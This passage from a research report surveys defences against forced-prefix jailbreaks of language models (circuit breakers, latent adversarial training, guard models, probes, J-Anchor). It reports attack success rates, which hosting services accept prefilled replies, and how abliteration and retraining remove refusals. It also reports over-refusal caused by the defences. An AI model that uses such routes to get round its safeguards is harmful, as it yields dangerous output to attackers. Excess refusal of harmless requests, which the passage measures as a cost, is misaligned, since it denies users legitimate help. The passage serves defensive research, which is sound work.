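Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and colleagues proposed in 2024, do not depend on refusal at all. They disrupt the internal activity that produces harmful text. The technique, also called representation rerouting, uses a set of harmful texts and a set of ordinary ones. Let h₀ be an activation in the original model and h the corresponding activation in the model being trained. Training minimises a weighted sum of

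max( 0, cos(h₀, h) ) on harmful text, and ‖ h₀ − h ‖ on ordinary text

The cosine is 1 when the two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore turns the activations on harmful text away from their original directions, until the later layers can no longer use them to continue the answer. The second term keeps the model unchanged on other text. A model trained this way often responds to an attack with nonsense instead of a refusal.

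The harmful texts include answers as well as requests, so training changes activations throughout a harmful reply. This should help against deep prefixes, and a November 2026 retest by Yang and colleagues supports this. They tested circuit breakers and Qi and colleagues' recovery training against one short phrase of agreement and a separate set of 500-token prefixes. The table gives attack success rates on StrongREJECT.

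| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, short prefix | Llama-3.1-8B, 500 tokens | Qwen3.5-4B, short prefix | Qwen3.5-4B, 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 90.4% | 77.3% | 91.7% |
| Recovery examples | 0.3% | 60.1% | 0.3% | 6.7% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.9% | 3.2% | 1.0% | 4.2% |

Results on two other sets of harmful requests were similar, and with circuit breakers the rate never exceeded 1.9% for the short prefix or 4.2% for the deep ones. Both methods stop the short prefix, but on Llama only circuit breakers still work at 500 tokens. After circuit-breaker training, Qwen3.5-4B refused 29.0% of the harmless requests in a test called OKTest, up from 11.7%. On Llama the increase was small, from 22.0% to 24.7%.

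*INSEP*, from the same month, found almost no benefit from circuit breakers on Qwen2.5-7B, where they lowered the harm score under forced prefixes only from 0.101 to 0.098. This is limited evidence against the method. The trained model was also nearly identical to the original in coherence, over-refusal and MMLU, so the training had probably changed the model little. *INSEP* used the published default settings, and a search for better ones raised the method's combined score for safety and usefulness from 0.459 to 0.763. The forced prefixes were also so weak that the undefended model scored only 0.101, which left little room for improvement.

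Researchers who were proposing rival defences ran both retests, and they had no special reason to tune circuit breakers well. That makes Yang and colleagues' favourable result more persuasive. It also means a developer cannot rely on the default settings and has to check that the training has changed the model.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training prepares a model for attacks that its developer has not thought of. Any successful attack must change the model's activations somehow, so the training changes them directly. It solves

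min over the weights θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, δ)

where δ is a disturbance added to the activations, ε limits its size, and L is a penalty that is high when the model gives a harmful answer. The inner step finds the disturbance that does most to produce a harmful answer. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite the disturbance. In the version designed for harmful requests, the loss also penalises the tokens of a sample harmful answer, so training affects how the model continues such an answer as well as how it starts a reply.

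In *INSEP*'s test on Qwen2.5-7B, this method reduced the harm score under forced prefixes from 0.101 to 0.002, the lowest of any defence. But the share of coherent replies fell from 99.0% to 86.5%, and the share that addressed the question fell from 98.7% to 83.3%. A harm classifier labels gibberish as safe, so incoherent replies may account for some of the improvement.

The model may also learn to refuse too much. On Llama-3.2-1B, *INSEP* measured an over-refusal rate of 86%. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* used latent adversarial training as a baseline and found that it reduced Llama-3-8B's compliance with harmless XSTest requests from 98% to 60%, while the fail-closed method reduced it only to 92%. Latent adversarial training stopped more of the forced prefixes than most methods in *INSEP*, but a developer might not want to release a model that refuses so many harmless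 requests.

### Why protection transfers unevenly

The fail-closed method trains the model only on complete refusals, so the model never has to respond to the start of a harmful answer during training. Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training both use the text of harmful answers, so the model receives much the same input as it would from an attacker's prefix, although neither method presents the text that way.

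This difference explains much of the pattern, but not all of it. Fail-closed training protected three models well without using harmful answers, so what a model learns from complete refusals can evidently carry over to harmful replies. How far it carries over seems to vary by model. A developer could not have told from the results on prompt attacks that Llama-3-8B would be the exception.

Training against different problems can also help a little. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* tested versions of Gemma-3-27B that had not been trained on forced prefixes, using prefixes for ClearHarm requests. Excess compliance fell from 52% in the original model to 34% after training against flattery, 34% after training against jailbreaks in the prompt, and 40% after training the model to stay calm when a user keeps rejecting its answers. The last version's effect on ordinary safety is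 unclear, because the main text reports that the success rate of harmful requests rose from 49% to 87%, while an appendix gives the same two figures as refusal rates.

*INSEP* allows a more direct comparison because its defence includes a term that trains the model to refuse after an agreeable opening. The defence reduced the harm score under forced prefixes from 0.101 to 0.062 without that term, and to 0.022 with it. The term reuses refusals the original model has already written and only adds an opening in front of them, so a developer already training a model against other attacks can include it with little extra work.

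## Checks and corrections while the model is generating

A host can defend against output-prefix injection without changing the weights. It can reject requests that contain a partly written reply, or check and correct the model's output during generation. In tests on small models, the best of these methods usually kept the attack's success rate to a few percent of requests, even after 500 forced tokens. All of them depend on the software that runs the model, so they protect a hosted service but not a downloaded copy.

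### Hosts that reject a partly written reply

The simplest measure is for the host to return an error if the last message in a request is labeled as the assistant's, so the forced prefix never reaches the model.

*Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* confirms that Anthropic still applies this rule to its newer models. OpenAI does not offer the feature either. Kien Do, a developer at the security company TrendAI, quotes an OpenAI engineer who would have liked to release it but said that "it gets around some of our policy/safety training".

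Hosts of open-weight models differ on whether customers can write the opening of a model's response. Amazon's Bedrock service returned an error when Do tried this with DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 8B. DeepSeek itself accepts prewritten openings as a beta feature, and its *Chat Completions API* describes a further option for supplying the reasoning that precedes the answer. Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud (2026) also document the feature for models they serve. SiliconFlow offers it only where the model does not reason first, so customers can use it with Qwen3 models after switching the reasoning off, but not with DeepSeek-R1. This restriction is not much of a safeguard, because a forced prefix with no reasoning broke gpt-oss-120b completely in FAR.AI's tests.

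A model can be exposed on one service and protected on another. Microsoft's Azure accepts forced openings on GPT-4o, although OpenAI's own service rejects them. On Bedrock, no attack reached Llama 3.1 8B, so the attack success rate was zero, while FAR.AI got harmful answers to 98.3% of requests from the same model using its full range of prefixes. Gateways, programs that pass requests on to many providers, make it harder to know which rule applies. The *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* page in the manual for LiteLLM, one such gateway, still lists Anthropic among the providers that accept openings, which is out of date for newer Claude models.

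Do made 420 attempts on each model to obtain malicious code or the model's confidential instructions. Some attempts succeeded on all seven models in the published results that accepted an opening, with success rates from 0.5% to 15.7%. Do recommends the message-order rule to anyone who serves a model, and expects the rule to have no effect on normal use.

Honest customers do lose something when they can no longer write the start of the model's reply. Besides the uses that Anthropic once recommended, Huawei Cloud lists code completion, story writing and email replies. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) describes a tool that now works better for data formats. The customer supplies a schema and the service guarantees that the reply matches it, whereas a forced opening brace only makes valid data more likely. Written instructions can cover preambles and role-play,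 though less reliably. There is no exact substitute for having the model continue from the middle of a line of code. Customers can paste the code into their own message and ask for the rest, but the model may repeat or rewrite it.

The rule also does not cover earlier messages. Do's most effective attacks invented earlier replies in which the assistant agreed to cooperate, then added a forced prefix. A host that checks only the last message would stop the prefix but let the invented replies through.

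According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, customers cannot turn off the model's reasoning, and if they send back a stored block of reasoning, the service checks whether anything before that block has changed since the model wrote it. Anthropic does not present these rules as defences against forced prefixes, but they would make it harder to skip the reasoning stage or to attach genuine reasoning to a doctored conversation.

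### Refusal examples in the prompt

A host that wants to keep accepting openings could put worked examples in front of each request and hope that the model imitates them. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, tested this on nine older open-weight models. If q₁, …, q_c are harmful questions and a₁, …, a_c are model answers to them, the first free token of the reply comes from

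P( · | q₁, a₁, …, q_c, a_c, x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

The weights stay the same, and the examples are simply more text for the model to continue.

Plain refusals made poor examples to put in the prompt because they show the model how to begin a reply, and the attacker has already written the beginning. Xue and colleagues therefore wrote example answers that start by agreeing, then switch to a refusal with the word "However". In one version, they drew each answer from a pool of six that switch at different points. Recovery training uses the same idea, but puts the examples in the training data.

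The table gives attack success rates with six forced tokens, as judged by a model. SorryBench, the less familiar of the two test sets, has 450 requests on 45 topics.

| Model | AdvBench, no examples | AdvBench, plain refusals | AdvBench, answers that turn | SorryBench, no examples | SorryBench, answers that turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 86.7% | 28.3% | 0.2% | 69.6% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.9% | 22.3% | 1.0% | 42.0% | 37.3% |
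| Vicuna-13B | 91.3% | 86.0% | 4.0% | 64.4% | 49.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.4% | 93.3% | 63.1% | 74.7% | 71.6% |

The turning answers appear to defend every model except Mistral very well on AdvBench, but most of the benefit disappears on SorryBench. Xue and colleagues observe that the method is often sensitive to how closely the examples resemble the request. They generated their example questions from ten categories of harm, so the prompt may have contained no examples similar to many of SorryBench's topics.

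This defence, too, weakened as the attacker forced more tokens. On Mistral-7B, the attack's success rate with turning answers rose from 18.9% at two forced tokens to 24.8% at four and 65.6% at eight. Adding a jailbreak to the request also weakened the defence. On Vicuna-7B, with a different set of requests, the attack succeeded 10% of the time with the prefix alone and 72% to 78% of the time when Xue and colleagues added one of three well-known jailbreak prompts.

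The "no free lunch" in the title refers to over-refusal. When the prompt included answers that agree and then reverse, most of the models refused many more harmless questions, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Xue and colleagues suspect that pretraining text contains too few passages with this kind of reversal.

A simpler cause may be that every example pairs a harmful question with a refusal, so nothing in the prompt shows the model when it should carry on. Qi and colleagues' recovery training also includes harmless requests with ordinary answers. A host could add such pairs to the prompt, although each one would take up space in every conversation. Using more refusal examples reduced attack success, and Xue and colleagues thought eight might be the best compromise between protection and length.

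### Guard models on the reply

A guard model checks the reply without changing how the main model generates it. The host sends the guard the request and the text so far, and stops the reply if the guard labels the text harmful. Unlike the main model, the guard is not continuing a harmful answer, and a longer prefix only gives it more harmful text to detect.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested two guard models on requests followed by the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 flagged 95.6% to 99.6% of them, depending on the set of requests, and Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged 91.0% to 94.9%. Gemma-2-9B with recovery training refused only about half the time after the same prefixes.

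Llama Guard wrongly flagged 1.3% of XSTest's dangerous-sounding but harmless requests and 13.2% of the exam questions in MMLU, while Granite Guardian flagged 8.6% and 3.1%, respectively. A host that compared the two on XSTest alone would choose Llama Guard, which would then block about one exam question in eight.

The host can also prompt the main model to judge whether its own reply so far is harmful. This self-check flagged 95.0% to 99.2% of the deep prefixes on Gemma-2-9B, but also 20.6% of XSTest. It worked poorly on reasoning models, which need to write at length before they can judge usefully.

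Guards take time and memory to run. Zhang and colleagues measured nearly half a second and 938 megabytes for a check on a 10,000-token reply, and both figures grow with the length of the text. A host can check once, after the model has finished, but by then it may have sent the harmful text to the customer. More frequent checks stop the reply sooner but require more computation. A guard that kept its intermediate results between checks would avoid rereading much of the text, so the amount of computation depends partly on how the host runs the guard.

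Commercial providers already use such classifiers. When one declines a request to Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports the policy area involved to the customer's program and lets it retry on another model. Claude Opus 5.5 has separate classifiers for cybersecurity and biology.

### SafeDecoding

SafeDecoding, which Zhangchen Xu and colleagues proposed in 2024, adjusts the probabilities of the first few tokens in a reply. The host runs a second copy of the model that has had extra training on refusals. The software raises the probability of tokens that are more likely under this copy than under the original, and lowers that of the others. The original model then continues alone, which limits the extra computation.

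SafeDecoding makes sense against attacks in the prompt, which leave the opening of the reply undecided, but it is poorly suited to forced prefixes. If the software counts tokens from the start of the response turn, the attacker's prefix fills the positions where SafeDecoding would have acted. If it counts from the first free token, SafeDecoding acts in the right place, but a copy of the model trained only on ordinary refusals has mostly learned how to begin a reply. A copy trained on recovery examples would be a better guide. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested SafeDecoding against forced prefixes, so its value against them remains unclear.

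### Any-Depth Alignment

Refusal training teaches a model to decide right after the assistant header whether to refuse. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that a second header in the middle of a reply might prompt the model to decide again. Their method, Any-Depth Alignment, inserts a header at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens.

At each checkpoint, the software makes a temporary branch of the conversation and adds the header to it. In the lookahead version, the model then writes up to 20 tokens on the branch. If a stock refusal phrase appears, the software sends the refusal to the user and ends the reply. Otherwise it discards the branch, and the model continues the original reply.

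The probe version generates no text. It takes the activation h at one token of the inserted header and calculates

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where w and b are numbers fitted beforehand. A high value of p means that the conversation looks harmful, and the software stops the reply. Because the model has already processed everything before the header, a check takes about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes, however long the reply is.

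Zhang and colleagues fitted a probe for each model on about 22,000 harmless and 11,000 harmful conversations, sampled every 25 tokens. The probes classified more than 99.5% of held-out examples correctly. Probes that read the latest token of the reply instead of an inserted header did worse on every family of models, so the header helps.

A 500-token prefix weakens recovery training but gives the probe more evidence. The activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped immediately after the prompt but moved apart as the reply grew. On Gemma-2-9B with 500-token prefixes, the probe caught 99.7% to 100% of attacks and the lookahead caught 79.2% to 93.6%. The probe's detection rate stayed close to 100% on all the models tested, at depths of up to 2,500 tokens.

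The lookahead can only bring out a refusal that the model would still give, so it did worse on models with weaker refusal training. Its advantage is not needing access to the model's activations. Zhang and colleagues could not read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, an older commercial model, but they imitated the second header with an extra message and raised the model's refusal rate to at least 90%.

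Jailbroken GPT models wrote both the harmful replies used to fit the probe and the prefixes used to test it, so its near-perfect scores may come partly from recognising a style of writing. Later tests by Yang and colleagues ease this concern, because the deep prefixes came from an abliterated Gemma 3 and the probe still held the attack's success rate to 8.9% or less on four newer models.

A business that adapts a model to its own work should retest the probe afterwards. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning of Gemma-2-9B, the probe still caught more than 99% of attacks with 100-token prefixes, but the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated attack on the prompt, rose from 2% to 44%.

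### How the refusal signal fades

Yang and colleagues' J-Anchor corrects the model's activations and lets generation continue. This requires measuring how strongly the model tends toward refusal at each token.

The measure comes from the Jacobian lens, a tool for relating a model's internal activations to words. For each layer, the lens estimates how a small change in the activations would affect the final layer on average, and therefore which words would become more likely. Yang and colleagues worked backwards from words such as "sorry", "cannot" and "unable" to find the directions in the activations that favour refusal. They found a direction for harmfulness in the same way, using words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". They express each score in standard deviations above the average for harmless conversations.

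They followed both scores through 572 attacks on Llama-3.1-8B with a short forced prefix. These are the averages in one middle layer:

| Attack and signal | First forced token | Last forced token | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful, refusal | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Successful, harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Failed, refusal | 2.16 | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Failed, harmfulness | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.80 |

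In the successful attacks, the model's tendency to refuse almost vanished while the harm signal remained. Kwon had found that this signal is still present at the end of the prompt. Yang and colleagues add that traces of it persist while the model writes the harmful answer.

The last column is weaker evidence than it appears, because the model is usually writing a refusal in a failed attack, so a high refusal score is expected. The scores at the last forced token are more informative because the model has not yet written anything of its own. The refusal score there was already more than twice as high in attacks that later failed as in those that succeeded. The prefix was the same in every case, so the difference must come from the requests.

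### How J-Anchor corrects the model

J-Anchor takes its reference point from the assistant header, before the forced prefix. Let R and H be the refusal and harmfulness scores there, and let Rₜ be the refusal score at a later token t. In simplified form, with a single refusal direction u in a single layer, the method has three rules:

act only if max(R, H) > 0.75

target: T = ρ × max(R, H)

correction at token t: add s × max(0, T − Rₜ) × u to the activation

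The constant ρ is 2 or 3 depending on the model, and s converts standard deviations back into the scale of the activations. The first rule is the gate, which leaves harmless requests alone. During the forced prefix, the software corrects every token that falls short of the target. Once the model is writing freely, the software corrects such tokens only when Rₜ drops below R. The full method applies these corrections along several refusal directions and across the middle layers of the network.

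Suppose a request scores 3 for refusal and 4 for harmfulness at the header, and ρ is 3. The target is 12. If the refusal score has fallen to 1 by the end of the prefix, the software adds a correction of 11 standard deviations. Once the model begins to write, the software intervenes only if the score falls below 3. At a score of 2, for example, it adds a correction of 10 standard deviations. The target in this example is four times the refusal score the model had before the attack, although Yang and colleagues call this restoring the refusal signal.

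The table compares J-Anchor with both versions of Any-Depth Alignment. It gives attack success rates on StrongREJECT, as Yang and colleagues measured them.

| Model and prefix | No defence | Lookahead | Probe | J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, short | 65.2% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 500 tokens | 90.4% | 6.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, short | 82.7% | 0.0% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
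| Gemma 4 E4B, 500 tokens | 92.3% | 0.3% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, short | 77.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 500 tokens | 91.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, short | 67.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, 500 tokens | 90.7% | 14.7% | 0.0% | 11.5% |

With J-Anchor, short-prefix attacks on the study's three main models succeeded at most 3.8% of the time across all three sets of harmful requests. J-Anchor did worst on Qwen3-8B, where the success rate was 11.5% according to one judge and 4.5% according to a second, so the true rate is uncertain. All the models are small, and Yang and colleagues turned off reasoning in the Qwen models.

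Simpler ways of pushing a model towards refusal did far worse. Adding a fixed refusal direction to every activation in Llama-3.1-8B still let 42.8% of short-prefix attacks succeed, and it made the model refuse 60.8% of XSTest's harmless requests.

### What each part of J-Anchor contributes

Yang and colleagues removed or changed one part of the method at a time. These are the results on Qwen3.5-4B, with attack success on StrongREJECT after 500 forced tokens:

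| Version | Attack success | XSTest refusals | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.0% | 6.4% | 87% |
| No gate | 0.3% | 8.8% | 43% |
| Same target for every request | 0.3% | 42.0% | 87% |
| Corrections in the prefix only | 18.2% | 6.4% | 87% |
| Corrections in free text only | 4.8% | 8.4% | 87% |
| Target ignores harmfulness | 20.8% | 8.0% | 87% |

The gate matters most for ordinary work. Without it, the software also corrects the model during mathematics problems, and accuracy falls by half. Over-refusal hardly changes, so a developer who tested only for refusals would miss the drop in accuracy. The drop may be so large because the software can disrupt a long calculation at many points.

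Corrections in the free text alone stopped most attacks. In Kwon's experiment, by contrast, adding a harm signal only to the tokens the model had generated restored almost no refusals. The two experiments used different models and different interventions. Kwon's signal marked the request as harmful, whereas J-Anchor pushes the model directly towards the words of a refusal and repeats the push whenever the effect wears off.

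The refusal directions may not always be essential. When Yang and colleagues applied the same rules along random directions, the attack still succeeded on 53% to 80.5% of requests with deep prefixes on three of the models, but on Gemma 4 the success rate fell to 0.3%. Any strong disturbance seems enough to stop that model from giving a harmful answer, though the success rate alone does not distinguish refusals from garbled replies.

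The gate is also the obvious target for an attacker. It depends entirely on how the model reacts to the request, so it can miss the same attacks as any monitor that reads only the prompt. Yang and colleagues tested 100 conversations in which an automated attacker led Qwen3.5-4B towards a harmful subject over several turns and then used a 500-token prefix. The gate opened at some point in 84 of them, and only one of those ended in a harmful reply. It never opened in the other 16, and 13 of those ended in a harmful reply. The attacker adapted to the defended model's replies, but Yang and colleagues did not test one that tries to keep the gate closed.

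However, the gate has the advantage of doing nothing when a request looks harmless, whatever opening the customer supplies. So a programmer who forces a table header or the first line of a function should notice no difference.

### The dispute over false alarms

Zhang and colleagues report that Any-Depth Alignment rarely interferes with harmless requests. On Gemma-2-9B, the lookahead flagged 6.2% of XSTest prompts and the probe flagged 0.4%, rates that a host could accept. Yang and colleagues measured higher refusal rates on their three main models, 37.6% to 48.0% with the lookahead and 8.4% to 60.4% with the probe, which a host could hardly accept.

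A small part of the gap comes from what each group counted. Zhang and colleagues counted only replies that a check flagged, not refusals the model gave on its own. Gemma-2-9B refused 14.0% of the same requests without any check. Yang and colleagues counted every refusal in the final reply. The effect of this difference is small because their undefended models refused only 6.0% to 12.0% of requests.

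The two groups may also have searched for different phrases in the lookahead. Yang and colleagues used the official list of refusal phrases for harmful requests but a broader list for harmless ones. A broader list makes false alarms more likely, and a host would have to use the same list for both kinds of request.

The choice of judge has a larger effect. Yang and colleagues first used WildGuard, a guard model that also recognises refusals, and then repeated the evaluation with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table gives the share of XSTest requests that each judge counted as refused, with WildGuard's figure first.

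| Model | No defence | Lookahead | Probe | J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6% / 6.8% | 40.8% / 11.6% | 8.4% / 6.8% | 7.6% / 7.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% / 2.8% | 25.6% / 12.4% | 21.2% / 3.2% | 5.6% / 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.0% / 4.4% | 48.0% / 20.4% | 40.8% / 4.8% | 6.4% / 6.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 12.0% / 9.2% | 37.6% / 18.8% | 60.4% / 12.8% | 16.0% / 15.6% |

By the second judge's scoring, the probe adds less than four percentage points on any model, and all four models refuse slightly less often with it than with J-Anchor. The lookahead still adds 5 to 16 points.

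The judges probably disagree about replies that stop partway. The second judge was instructed to accept any genuine attempt to help, so if the probe ended a useful answer after a few sentences, that judge could count it as help while WildGuard counted it as a refusal. The customer would still have lost the rest of the answer, so the lower figures may make the probe look better than it is.

Mathematics scores help show whether a probe wrongly interrupts harmless answers, since a cut-off solution earns no marks. On Llama-3.1-8B, Yang and colleagues used the probe that Zhang and colleagues had released, and scores on two sets of mathematics problems did not change. No probe had been released for Qwen3.5-4B or Gemma 4, so Yang and colleagues trained new ones with the official code. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, then fell from 94% to 86% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 94% to 85%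 for Gemma 4. On MATH500 it fell from 92% to 80% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 90% to 87% for Gemma 4. Zhang and colleagues' own probe had flagged none of these problems on Gemma-2-9B.

The original claim therefore seems to hold for the probe on some models, but not necessarily on new ones. Either the training recipe suits the newer models badly or Yang and colleagues did not tune it well, but their results do not show which. A host would have to fit a probe for each model and test it on ordinary work as well as on refusals. The lookahead seems to refuse too often on all four models, whichever judge is right.

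### Whom these methods protect

Whoever runs the software can leave out any of these measures. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend their method mainly for servers that an operator controls.

Hosting companies and their customers' users gain the most, because the attacker can send requests but cannot change the server. A business that runs an open-weight model for its staff or customers benefits in the same way if it sets up the protection itself. According to Do, three common programs for serving models, Ollama, vLLM and TGI, accept partly written replies by default. For a business that doesn't need forced prefixes, the message-order rule is the easiest first step. A guard or a probe also helps against attacks in the prompt, which the rule does not address.

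People who run a model at home would benefit only if the check is on by default in the software they install. It could then stop someone who edits the start of a reply out of curiosity and doesn't know how to change anything else. It wouldn't stop someone who looks for a version without it.

A developer could distribute a check as part of the model's code, but the user could still load the same weights in another program. Zhang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both leave the weights unchanged, and neither group reports testing such a release. Zhang and colleagues suggest training special tokens to give a clearer signal of harm than the assistant header does. The weights would then contain part of the check, but the software would still have to insert the tokens and act on the result.

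*ShallowDefend* comes closer to a check that needs no extra software, since it trains the model to assess each request before answering. But a user who controls the response turn can write that assessment himself, much as FAR.AI wrote gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. A model could also learn to insert its own safety tokens, but the user could block them, as Sel and colleagues blocked their model's retraction commands.

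## Attackers who can also change the weights

Anyone who can force a prefix on a downloaded model can also change the model's weights. This is the basis of an objection to safety recovery examples, consistency training and every other defence that a developer stores in the weights. It runs as follows:

1. Users can remove a model's refusals by editing or retraining its weights.
2. This is cheap, and edited copies of many models are already public.
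3. A defence is worth no more than the cheapest way round it.
4. Resistance to forced prefixes therefore adds nothing.

The evidence largely supports the claims about removal and cost. But the conclusion follows only if everyone who might misuse the model can get an edited copy as easily as they can force a prefix, and if the copy is as useful to them.

### How reliably users can remove refusal

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that abliteration raised the share of harmful BeaverTails requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered from 13% to 85%. Starting the model's response with a short agreeable opening, without abliteration, raised it only to 20%.

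That gap overstates the advantage of editing because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the edit on each request, counting a success if any worked, but only one fixed opening. Still, on two defended versions of the model, ten edits chosen in advance did 85% as well, on average, as all 96.

Retraining is even harder to resist. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, most of them forms of further training. For each model and attack, they searched for the settings that did the most damage while preserving at least 90% of the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, every model, including five with published defences, scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. The 21 models had at most about 8 billion parameters. In preliminary tests, the larger Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B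 scored 0.86 and 0.93, so size offers no obvious protection.

### How cheap it has become

Until late 2025, removing refusals took a working knowledge of how a model is built. An automated tool then reduced the job to a single command, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). On Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, people published about 89 new models with refusals removed per month in the 22 months before the tool appeared, and about 338 per month in the four and a half months afterwards.

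10a Labs counted 3,471 of these models between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies that are easier to run on ordinary computers. The copies also make the models very hard to withdraw. One account that had published 936 of them has disappeared from Hugging Face, but further copies remain in circulation. The counts are approximate because a language model sorted the entries and nobody checked the results.

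Once one person removes a model's refusals and shares the result, anyone can download it, and many do. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face with an average of 15,461 downloads each. That average is misleading because only about 8% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads. Nobody had to remove refusals from the most popular entry, Mistral-7B-v0.1, which had 20 million downloads. It is a base model that its developer released without refusal training.

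It also points to an even easier route. If a developer publishes a base model alongside a carefully defended chat model, attackers can simply use the base model, which has no refusals to bypass.

### What blocking one route is worth

Suppose that a forced prefix costs some attacker p, an edited copy costs e, and a jailbreak written into the request costs j. Each figure includes time, money, skill and any loss in the quality of the answers. An attacker who knows all three routes pays min(p, e, j). If the developer makes forced prefixes useless, the attacker's cost rises by

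max( 0, min(e, j) − p )

A prefix defense adds no work for an attacker only when the attacker already has another route that takes no more effort than the prefix. When FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, a published jailbreak took 15 minutes to get working and a forced prefix took 150 minutes. A developer in that position should fix the jailbreak first.

Suppose that an attack takes 1 unit of effort with a prefix, 2 with an edited copy and 10 with a jailbreak. Blocking only prefixes raises the minimum effort from 1 to 2, and blocking only edited copies leaves it at 1. Blocking both raises it to 10, far more than either defence achieves alone. The objection relies on assessing one defence while every other route stays open, and almost any single defence would fail that test.

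The developer has to block several routes of attack at once, because leaving one easy route open removes most of the benefit. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) observes that there are few ways to defend an open-weight model and many ways to compromise it.

### Whether an edited copy is as good

Struppek and colleagues compared abliteration, which edits a model's weights, with forced prefixes on three recent models. They ran each ClearHarm request five times on an abliterated version of each model, with no prefix. The table shows those results alongside the prefix results for the original models. For gpt-oss-120b, the prefix results are for attacks that left the reasoning stage empty.

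| Model | Abliterated version, 5 runs | Any kind of prefix, 115 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 78.2% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 91.6% | 97.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.3% | 100% |

Editing the weights works about as well for an attacker as trying all 115 prefixes. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, an attacker limited to five tries with the best single kind of prefix did far worse, at 32.4%, but the gap was much smaller on the other two models.

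Success rates are a poor measure of how good the answers were, so Struppek and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 compare the best answer from each route to each request for clarity, completeness and depth. On gpt-oss-120b, it chose the prefix attack's answer 86.9% of the time. On the Qwen models, it chose the edited version's answer 85.8% of the time for Instruct and 92.2% for Thinking. A prefix written for Qwen3-Next Thinking did better than the general-purpose ones, but GPT-5.2 still chose its answers only 28.5% of the time.

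The comparison is preliminary and relies on one judge. It also favours the prefix, which had many more answers to choose from, so the Qwen results are more reliable than the gpt-oss one. If all three results hold up, the value of blocking forced prefixes varies by model. On gpt-oss-120b, it would push attackers towards a method that gives worse answers, but on Qwen3-Next it would do little to hinder an attacker who knows where to find an edited copy.

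Editing a model's weights can damage it, but the damage may be slight. When Kuo and colleagues edited the undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its score on the MMLU knowledge test fell only from 68.0% to 67.0%, and its score for following ordinary instructions rose.

### Attackers who cannot use an edited copy

A hosting company's customers cannot edit the weights, but they may well be able to force a prefix, since several hosts accept partly written replies. Prefix-resistant weights protect such a service even if its operator doesn't know about the attack. This protection matters most for the largest models, which few people can run themselves. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, sizes that suit a laptop or a home graphics card.

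Some hosts, however, serve edited weights. 10a Labs describes Venice.ai, a commercial service that paid for an uncensored version of a Mistral model and also sells access to an abliterated version of GLM 4.7 Flash. An attacker who is content with one of these models can rent it without editing or downloading anything. The point about hosts therefore holds only where no service offers an edited version of the model the attacker wants.

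Some evidence also suggests that small differences in convenience matter. 10a Labs counted software projects on GitHub that use uncensored models and found that new projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began before the automated tool multiplied the supply of models. It coincided with the growth of Ollama, a program that installs a model with one command and that about 43% of the projects mention. If saving a few steps matters that much to these developers, adding a few should deter some people. But the same figures show that developers can already install uncensored models with one command.

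### Resisting edits and prefixes together

*INSEP*, which researchers at J.P. Morgan published in 2026, tries to make both routes harder at once. In abliteration, the attacker estimates the refusal direction by taking the difference between the model's average activation on harmful prompts and its average on harmless ones. The defence trains the model so that this estimate gives the attacker almost nothing to remove.

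Let s be the position of a prompt's activation along that line. The separability of the two kinds of prompt is

d = ( mean of s for harmful − mean of s for harmless )² / ( variance of s for harmful + variance of s for harmless )

The model cannot lower d simply by shrinking all its activations, because the top and bottom of the fraction would shrink together. It could lower d by forgetting the difference between harmful and harmless requests, but then it would no longer know what to refuse. The other three parts of the loss guard against this:

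w₁ × d / d₀ + w₂ × R + w₃ × C + w₄ × P

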